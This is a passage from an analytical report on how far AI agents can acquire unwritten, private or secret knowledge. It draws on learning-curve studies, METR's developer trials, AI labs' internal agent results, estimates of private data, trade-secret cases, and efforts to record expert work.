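In the data, δ, the share of experience that survives each month, was about 0.96, so about 61% (0.96¹²) survives a year. If a firm builds q planes a month, its experience stops growing at E = q/(1 − δ) = 25q, when the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. A firm that builds three planes a month levels off at the equivalent of 75 planes, however many it has built in total. If it drops to one a month, its experience falls towards 25. Benkard estimated that doubling experience cuts labour by 35 to 40%, so losing two-thirds of its experience would eventually make the firm spend about twice as many hours on each plane.

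Know-how from one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to another. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a model with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and built it alongside the older models in the same plants. Benkard's estimates imply that about 70% of the production tasks overlapped.

Unlike the ordinary learning curve, the model fits both the fall in hours and the later rise. Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike in late 1977 and the cost of building several versions of the product at once, but they fitted less well. Earlier studies may have missed forgetting because they used military contracts with smooth production, where fast learning with some forgetting is hard to distinguish from slower learning without it.

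But he inferred the forgetting from the timing of output, without records of who worked on which plane, so he could not separate workers who grew rusty from workers who left or changed jobs. Whichever it was, the drawings were not enough. Production of Fogbank had stopped for years before anyone tried to revive it, whereas Lockheed was building L-1011s throughout and presumably had all its own paperwork. The loss was also temporary in that new workers could learn the job, though only by building aircraft.

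### Sixteen developers and their own code

Software should be an easier case for AI than aircraft assembly because the product is text, and an agent (a model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as editing files and running programs) can read all of it. But a 2025 METR trial showed that experienced programmers knew a lot that the code did not convey.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and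 Anthropic's models of the time.

The developers studied by METR (2025) expected AI to cut their time per task by 24%. AI increased that time by 19%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR considered people's poor judgement of their own speed a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. One was that the models lacked the developers' undocumented knowledge of the code. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, but said it was very hard to give the model that kind of context. He could state the fact when he spoke to the researchers, but the difficulty was thinking of it before the model made the mistake. McDermott found the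 same with the specialists at DEC.

This part of the study rests on what developers said, and the researchers did not measure how much time the missing knowledge added. They gave four other reasons for the slowdown, which overlap with this one: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' great familiarity with their projects, the size of the code, and unreliable output. Developers who know a project well already work quickly alone, so an assistant can save them less time. The developers were slowed down more on tasks they already knew well. On unfamiliar tasks, the AI could have the advantage, and one developer learned from it about a testing function in his own project that he had not known existed.

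### What changed after 2025

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
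| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR called its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

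If the returning developers really did go from being slower with AI to being faster with it within a year, better models seem to have needed less of the unwritten knowledge behind their projects, or inferred more of it from the code. Little of that knowledge would have been written down in that time.

By November 2026 METR was testing agents on much longer and more open-ended work, which it described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), agents kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

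That could reflect poor judgement in general, or ignorance of what METR's researchers already had, what they had tried, and what they were looking for. A capable new employee might make an equally useless proposal in the first week, but colleagues would then explain in conversation why it was no use.

### Agents inside the company that built them

OpenAI's agents have a better chance of learning what the company's documents leave out, because they work inside it, on its projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

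Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the latter as core software engineering. Monitoring suits agents well because a training run produces a continuous stream of numbers that contains many of the signs of trouble. Code that serves models has to work with particular hardware and with other teams' systems, so writing it may depend more on knowledge that those teams have not written down. It may also simply be harder, and the success rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

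The rise since March is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, which is new know-how that nobody could have had much of two years earlier. But if better models account for even half of the improvement, much of what held agents back in March cannot have been knowledge that only people could have.

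Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that some OpenAI teams stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now did that work. In these sessions, people bring problems to colleagues who have seen them before, which is one of the main ways unwritten knowledge spreads through a company. Apparently agents could work out enough of this knowledge from the code and error messages, or did not need it. But people still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

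Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement about research. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, though it included complaints about "AI slop" that were unlikely to help its marketing.

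METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a broadly similar picture of another company. It measured progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate and judged that AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the report itself leaves out knowledge the company has, and readers have to take a good deal on trust.

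### Tacit, or only out of reach?

An agent may fail at a company's work because the knowledge it needs is tacit, or because it lacks access to a file, any memory of last week or permission to act. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which nobody has documented and people may not even be aware of. An agent can infer implicit context only if it can see the relevant records.

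In one of her examples, an engineer at a semiconductor factory changed the data that his measuring software collected for its own use. Other teams complained because they had come to rely on that data, which he had never meant to share. Their reliance was visible in their code but not in his, so an agent with access to all the factory's software might have foreseen the problem, but one restricted to his project could not have.

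More access to an organisation's records helps less when nobody recorded the reason for a decision. In several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture, researchers used AI to reconstruct a program's design from its code. The AI mostly succeeded in recovering the parts and their connections, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led to them. Different ideas can lead to the same code, so this result doesn't establish Shaw's view that only humans can create such abstractions. A fair test would compare the AI with a good engineer who had never met the designers.

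Some of the missing knowledge comes through people's senses. Shaw visited a chemical plant whose owners had moved its operators into a new central control room. The operators had less control there than the owners had expected, because they had been used to noticing a new smell or a change in sound as they walked round the plant. An agent with every document and instrument reading from the plant would have missed these signs too. Shaw also reports that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is trying to rehire senior engineers. This is evidence that their experience mattered, but she does not say how much of it Ford could have written down before they left.

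Memory is a separate problem, and it may explain some of what looks like a lack of tacit knowledge. The developers in METR's first trial had five years' experience of their projects, while their AI assistant started each task more or less as a newcomer. A human newcomer remembers being corrected, but an agent can use a correction in later tasks only if someone saves it where the agent will find it. Saved corrections do have an advantage over the knowledge of Lockheed's workforce, because they stay with the company when orders fall and workers leave.

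An AI agent that stops to ask for permission can also appear to lack knowledge. The Rundown AI recounts a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. A firm that counted only work completed without human involvement would record this as a failure, even though the agent lacked only permission.

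A trial could separate these causes by giving the same agent the same tasks under different conditions. Suppose it completes 40% of them with the code alone, 55% when it can also read the company's messages and past decisions, and 70% when it can also ask a colleague questions. Lack of access would then account for 15 points of the original 60-point shortfall, and things people could say but had not written down would account for another 15. The remaining 30 would be a mixture of tacit knowledge and inability, and comparing the agent with a new employee and a veteran would help separate the two.

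OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* is weaker evidence. It finds that the companies furthest ahead with AI use the same models as everyone else, but give their agents more context and tools. OpenAI sells those agents, and firms that organise their files well are probably better run in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the context itself contributed. The finding does fit the other cases, where much of what agents lacked was available within the organisation, in records they could not open or from colleagues they could not ask.

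## How much written knowledge is private, secret or unpublished?

An AI agent that lacks a colleague's notes may need only permission to read them. A great deal of written knowledge outside companies is also withheld, because people do much of their writing in emails, messages and records that web crawlers can't open.

### Public and private text

The best-known estimates of public text come from the research organisation Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (2022, updated 2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, multiplies the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page. Outsiders can only estimate the number of pages, so the range is wide. Much of that text is too low in quality to train on, but developers can use good text more than once. Epoch AI's online summary of the update, which has the same title, adjusts for both and gives an estimate of about 300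 trillion usable tokens.

The Educating Silicon blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives rough totals for private text. The last two rows of the table come from that post, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Text | Trillions of tokens | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Pages listed by search engines | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
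| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Usable public text | 300 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Stored email | 1,200 | not given |
| Stored instant messages | 650 | not given |

By these figures, private messages amount to about six times the usable public text, but only about 60% of the whole web. The second comparison is fairer because the email is also unfiltered for quality and presumably includes many copies of the same message. The email figure of 900 trillion words seems plausible, since it works out to about 225,000 words, or two or three novels, for each of roughly 4 billion users. However, the total is proportional to the assumed size of the average mailbox.

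Medical records are easier to estimate because some hospitals have counted theirs. In 2023 a team at NYU Langone Health reported training a model on 4.1 billion words of notes about 387,000 patients, or about 10,600 words each. A similar project at the University of Florida had 82 billion words on about 2.5 million patients, or about 33,000 each. If every American's notes were between these two lengths, the country's total would be 5 to 15 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon put the training sets of 2024 at about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is probably too high, because people who have been in hospital have longer records than most.

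Company files are the hardest to count, since firms rarely reveal what they keep. One exception is the energy company Enron, whose emails an American regulator published while investigating its collapse. Researchers use a collection of about 500,000 messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. It later became part of the Pile, an open set of training data, so some models have learned from one company's private correspondence. But emails from Enron's managers around 2000 are a poor guide to how much a typical firm writes today.

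These totals are also a poor measure of how much useful knowledge is missing. A model may learn less from a million messages about lunch than from one page describing a manufacturing process.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that a business takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The US Supreme Court described an example in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974). Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on growing synthetic crystals for radiation detectors, and at first could make only crystals less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it had grown a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Several employees then left to join or found a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had grown a 17-inch crystal by April 1970.

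Bicron needed about eight months to do what had taken Harshaw 17 years. The difference shows how much the knowledge was worth, but not how much of it could have been written down. Harshaw claimed 40 trade secrets in purifying the raw materials, growing the crystals and enclosing them, and the trial court barred Bicron from using 20 of them. But the former Harshaw employees also brought years of practice, so an outsider with only Harshaw's process documents would probably have taken longer than eight months, as Pakistan did with a proven bomb design.

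### Classified government material

In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison estimated that the American government classified 330 million pages in 2001, based on 33 million classification decisions at about ten pages each. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages in a year. Many classified pages are routine or repeat other pages, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much secret knowledge there is. At 500 tokens a page, a year of classified pages would come to about 165 billion tokens, only about 1% of a training set of 15 trillion.

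Outsiders can rediscover some classified knowledge by working on the same problem. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently published essentially the same method in 1977, only four years after Cocks found it, and it became a foundation of internet security.

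Cocks's method followed from published mathematics, unlike a submarine's location last Tuesday or the right setting of the laboratory dial, which can't be derived from published work.

### Results that nobody published

Published methods often leave out details, and some studies are never published. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues measured how many antidepressant trials had gone unpublished. American companies must register drug trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use them to get a drug approved, so the researchers could compare the journals with a nearly complete list from the FDA's files. Of 74 trials of 12 drugs, 23 had not been published.

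Most of the missing trials had disappointing results. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Someone who read every journal article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did. Reading the FDA's reviews, many of which are public, could correct both errors. Reporting has since improved. Turner's group found in 2022 that nearly half of the unfavourable trials of four newer antidepressants had been reported accurately, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs.

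No regulator keeps a list of failed laboratory experiments, though records of them can help train AI models. In 2016, chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a model on old laboratory notebooks, including reactions that had produced nothing useful, and used it to choose conditions for growing new crystals. Its choices worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for choices based on the chemists' own experience. The result covers only one family of compounds in one laboratory, but the notebooks already existed, and typing them up took no new research.

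### Findings that AI companies hold back

AI companies now produce knowledge that they withhold. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

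Anthropic had published earlier findings of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to publish such work when it is harmless and withhold it when it might not be, though two cases are too few to be sure.

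Keeping the December findings secret will probably only delay their rediscovery. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same. The announcement makes the search a little easier, because other researchers now know that there is something to find and that it does not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to expect rediscovery, since they are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

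### How private writing reaches a model

A model can use a private document without being trained on it. If an employee gives an agent access to a folder, the agent reads the files for its task, but the numbers inside the model don't change, so the files' contents don't reach other customers' copies. Training does change those numbers, so something from the document may later appear in an answer to a stranger. Owners of secrets are often willing to let a model read their documents but not train on them.

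In 2024 Microsoft installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. The model could read classified files but did not learn from them, because it might then have revealed one agency's secrets to someone in another who was not cleared to see them. A government could still train a model on classified documents, but it would have to guard the model as closely as the most secret of those documents. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem, and NYU dealt with it by training its own model and using it within the hospital system.

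Developers also buy access. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists data from third-party partnerships among its training sources, alongside public material and information that the company's researchers provide or generate. Licences suit owners who want to sell their content, such as newspapers with a paywall, but a chemical company whose profits depend on a secret process has much less reason to sell it.

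Private text can also enter training data through users' prompts, under rules that depend on the kind of account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in June 2026, excludes data from business products and the API (the service through which programmers connect to its models) from training unless the customer opts in. It also excludes temporary chats. Consumers can opt out in their settings, but Codex, the coding agent, has a separate control for the user's full working environment, which the ChatGPT setting does not affect. A user could easily turn off one and think both were off.

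Anthropic also treats consumers and businesses differently. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, people with Free, Pro or Max accounts choose whether the company may use their data to improve Claude, including data from using Claude Code with those accounts. The change did not apply to commercial, government or education products, or to the API. Consumers can now also bring material from elsewhere into their accounts. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, adds details about longer tasks in which Claude works with other companies' apps.

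### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 these rules became part of a public argument about mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, found by AI agents, that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

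Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been developing a similar approach. On 15 August they had proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity. They had been putting their unpublished drafts into Codex. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster called OpenAI's use of a force "a bright red flag". The idea came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions but got no answer. He stressed that he did not know whether it had and was not accusing anyone.

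OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It said it had given the agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow an outside force, so the idea of using one didn't have to come from Buckmaster's drafts. According to OpenAI, its agents had first solved the Euler problem without a force, which is a different result from the pair's. OpenAI considers the proofs significantly different, but Buckmaster disputes that the approaches differed significantly.

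OpenAI at first said it was unlikely that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

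The two statements are compatible, because the second covers only two months of a project that had been going for most of a year. Those months include the August breakthrough, which would have been the most useful thing to learn. The denial leaves out the earlier drafts, but at that stage the pair were largely building on published papers, which the agents may also have read in the stored copy of the internet they could search. If the denial is true, the prompts probably contributed little or nothing. Outsiders cannot check the denial without seeing OpenAI's training records, and it is unclear whether Buckmaster had a business or a consumer account. He has asked for an independent investigation.

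Both sides agree that a rumour reached OpenAI. On 1 September the company heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it started its own attempt the same day. About 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours. The rumour apparently contained no mathematics, but it suggested that such problems were now within reach, which was useful to anyone with that much computing power. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. If many decide they can't, the amount of withheld knowledge will grow.

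### Working a secret out from the product

A company that sells a product also reveals some evidence of how it made the product. In the crystal case, the Supreme Court noted that trade secret law does not forbid reverse engineering, which means working out from a finished product how somebody made it.

Video games are a good example because publishers sell the finished program but usually keep its source code, the version programmers write and read, private. A program called a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code for a piece of the game, run it through the same compiler, and compare the output with the original. If any instruction differs, they adjust the code and try again. This used to take a group of volunteers years for a moderately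 large game.

In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) reports that AI has made reverse engineering video games so easy that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced in October that it was closing. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, said recent models such as GPT-6 Astra followed complex directions better and combined clues from different files, but he thought they still needed guidance and human review. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site had used progress bars to motivate its volunteers. Encounter complained that people now used AI just to push the numbers up.

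AI does well at this because the comparison is automatic and exact and takes very little compute, so an agent can make thousands of guesses and keep only the ones that match. But a match does not prove that the agent has recovered what the original programmers wrote, because "double the speed" and "add the speed to itself" may compile to the same instruction. The reason a programmer doubled the speed is also lost, unless something else in the game reveals it.

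Koebler also describes AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, and calls them mostly functional. The check is weaker for these clones because their makers can compare what the clone and the original do only in the situations they think to try. For a physical product, each comparison may take weeks. Los Alamos could compare new batches of Fogbank with old samples, but still had to find out by experiment which impurity mattered.

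Guesses about some withheld knowledge cannot be checked. When a drug company abandons a compound after a failed trial, rivals have no product to study to work out why. An AI might guess that a company turned down a merger because it feared a lawsuit, but if the directors never explained their decision, a wrong guess would look as good as a right one. By contrast, anyone who suspects a weakness in a cipher can test it by trying to break a message. This is another reason to doubt that the findings of December 2026 will stay with two companies.

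### Secrets that rivals can change

Stolen or rediscovered knowledge also differs in how long it stays useful. The conditions for growing a 17-inch crystal will work as well in ten years as they do today, and Harshaw could not change them to stop Bicron from using them. But a builder that plans to bid $10 million for a contract can bid $9 million instead if it finds out that a competitor knows its plan. To exploit plans and intentions, an AI would need continuing access to them without its rivals noticing.

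Many secrets combine lasting knowledge with details that soon go out of date. During the Second World War, British codebreakers' knowledge of how the German Enigma machine worked remained useful for years, but they had to work out new settings every day. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its U-boats, and the codebreakers could read hardly any of the U-boats' messages until December.

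The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 are permanent mathematical facts, but they will become less useful as banks, governments and websites move to the new standards. They will still have some use, because a spy who recorded encrypted messages before the change can decrypt them afterwards.

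## Can AI capture unwritten knowledge by recording people at work?

A company can capture some unwritten knowledge by recording what its skilled staff do and training a model on the records. It can also pay experts to write examples and grade a model's answers, or have a model question people and describe the pattern in their choices. These methods rely less on experts' explanations than the builders of expert systems did, though each still misses part of what an expert knows.

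### Copying the best customer-support agents

The most detailed evidence comes from an American software company whose support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer small businesses' technical questions by text chat. Agents spend most of each chat working out what is wrong. The best agents tend to ask more questions before suggesting a fix, but managers who coach weaker agents often just tell them to be quicker.

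*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies a tool meant to pass on the unwritten habits of skilled customer-support agents. Its developer took GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on past chats, along with records of how long each chat took and whether the agent solved the problem. The training gave more weight to chats by top performers. The tool then suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

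The study covered 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the tool. Most of these started in late 2020 or early 2021. The company could train only a few people at a time, so members of the same team got the tool in different months. The economists could therefore compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who did not have it yet. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the result, but a small randomised pilot found similar effects.

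Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth did not get measurably faster and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New agents who had used the tool for two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who had not used it.

These gains are what one would expect if the tool was spreading the habits of the best agents, who had the least to learn from it. The agents' writing also fits this explanation. The similarity between strong and weak agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the tool, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, and the weaker agents changed their writing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since the customers' questions may have changed too. When the tool broke down, agents who had followed its advice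 closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something, but breakdowns were too rare to measure the effect precisely.

The tool made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats, and the logs did not show what an agent had considered and rejected. Customer support also suits the method unusually well, because nearly all the work happens in text and the company records whether it went well. Even there, results vary. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that AI help improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them solve more problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers.

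### Having a model describe what experts do

A tool that suggests replies can pass on a habit without anyone stating it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to put such habits into words in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real online maths lessons in which a child had just made a mistake. One child, told that Mike had four cookies and ate three, answered that he had ten left. The original tutor, a novice, only praised the attempt. An expert teacher later wrote a better reply, suggesting that tutor and child draw four cookies and erase three.

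The researchers gave 320 such conversations, each with both replies, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort first, asking probing questions and encouraging another try. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step framework that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

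They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored maths, and kept the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. Everyone saw the same three worked examples, and every group except one also received a set of guidelines. Each person replied to five mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' scores fell below the experts' scores on the same conversations.

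| Guidelines given to novices | Gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' account, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's account, without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's account from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step version scored about as well as the experts, although the margin of error is too wide to show they were equal. They also did clearly better than novices with the interview framework. The conversations evidently contained something useful that the interviews had missed, but the format mattered too, since the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o was limited to three steps.

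Novices in the eight-step group scored higher than the interview group for caring, but not significantly higher for usefulness. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job". Experts could easily have told novices to open with praise, and some colleges already publish similar advice. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, they scored about the same overall with general tutoring tips from college websites as with the eight steps, though the eight steps made them more useful.

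So the title is an overstatement. A guideline can help novices without describing how experts think, and nobody measured whether the children learned more. Using GPT-4o as the judge is a smaller problem, because its overall ratings agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors, and a model from another company gave similar results. The experiment does show that a model can turn a few hundred examples into advice a beginner can use, without the experts having to explain their thinking.

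### Questioning employees and reading their notes

A company may also have a model interview its employees. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent to work out what the columns in a company's data table meant. It started with junior employees and followed up whenever someone named a colleague who might know more. After each answer, it revised its description, scored it and looked for gaps. Over 864 trials, it recovered the complete description 94.9% of the time, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who knew everything at the start.

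But the employees were language models too. Someone in the simulated company could state each missing fact, so the trials tested whether the agent could find that person and ask the right question. This skill would help an agent learn much of the local knowledge in a real firm. It would help less with an employee who cannot explain what she does, or who would rather not, perhaps because she fears losing her job, which a simulated employee has no reason to fear.

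Notes written during the work can preserve a judgement before the person forgets it or tidies it up. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts laboratory notebooks into instructions for AI agents. It labels each relevant remark as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion, and keeps that label attached to the instruction. Without the labels, an agent might read a scientist's doubt about a measurement as an order to discard the measurement, or treat a firm instruction to remove bad data as just an opinion. The paper tested seven set-ups on three laboratory sessions, and only its own avoided both mistakes.

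Three sessions are too few to show that the method is reliable, and Liu and colleagues say they do not claim to recover "expertise that the scientist never recorded". Cho's group claims more, but it had different material. From hundreds of replies to similar mistakes, a model can infer a habit that is not explicit in any single reply. A notebook may mention a problem only once, so if the scientist left out the reason for a decision, the model may have no pattern to infer it from.

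### Paying experts to write examples

Many jobs leave no record of whether the work was good. A computer can check whether a program runs, but has no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to create such tests. According to a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), people working through the data company Mercor write questions that users might ask, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what makes an answer good.

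This has become a large business. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI developers, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). It has since raised another $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (TrustList, *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*). Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor says about 30,000 people work through it each week, which would make their average pay about $500 a week, so most must earn far less than $400 an hour or work few hours.

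An ideal answer, like a support chat, can contain habits that its writer could not explain. A list of criteria contains only what the expert managed to state, so part of the knowledge engineer's problem returns. Grading helps because an expert may recognise a fault in an answer that she would never have thought to list. But someone who invents a task also decides which facts to include, so the model gets little training in picking out what matters in a real office.

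Coverage is also uneven across occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 public AI tests together cover only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American occupations, or about 5%. They cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells this kind of material, so it benefits from pointing out gaps. Developers' private data may also cover more.

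### Recording the office

Recording ordinary work means that nobody has to invent tasks. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots on their work computers. Meta said that models meant to operate computers "need real examples of how people actually use them". The chief technology officer told an employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026).

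More than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's recording of their keystrokes and mouse movements. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later in June, the company paused the whole programme over security concerns, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* (Fadilpašić, 2026). As of late October, accounts still conflicted on whether any model had been trained on the recordings.

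Screen recordings should be good at showing how someone gets through a menu or moves figures between two programs, which people rarely write down, but they are worse at showing why. If an accountant opens an invoice, pauses for a minute and rejects it, the recording contains the pause and the click but not her suspicion. A model might infer the reason from many similar cases if the clue was on the screen, but not if a colleague had warned her about the supplier over lunch. Film and sensors could record more of the physical side of work, though they raise separate problems.

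### Why would anyone help?

Meta announced the recording the same month it told staff it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. People who expect a model to replace them have reason to keep what they know to themselves.

Suppose a specialist's know-how earns her an extra $30,000 a year and she expects this to last ten years. If teaching a model raises her chance of losing it all by 40 percentage points, the expected cost to her is $120,000, ignoring interest. At $400 an hour, she would have to work 300 hours to break even. But if 50 other people can teach the model the same thing, refusing will hardly protect her income, so she may as well take the money. One woman in the 凤凰网 feature lost work in content marketing to AI, then took a job training models through Mercor because she needed the income. Workers with common skills can withhold them from developers only by acting together. A specialist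 with rare knowledge has more power to refuse, and developers are also least likely to get that knowledge elsewhere.

Workers also find it harder to withhold what they know when the record is a by-product of their job. Managers at the software company estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a support agent's pay, so an agent who kept her best methods out of the log would have lost money. Top agents supplied many of the tool's best examples and gained little from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may need to pay people for contributing to a model's training as well as for helping customers.

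Employers face a similar choice about training. Teaching a junior takes up a senior's time now and benefits the firm years later, so a firm that expects AI to do the work by then has less reason to train juniors. Workers may also invest less in their own skills, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list among the risks of AI that captures local knowledge. If the AI then can't do the work well enough, the firm could lack both adequate records and people who remember how to do it, as Los Alamos did with Fogbank.

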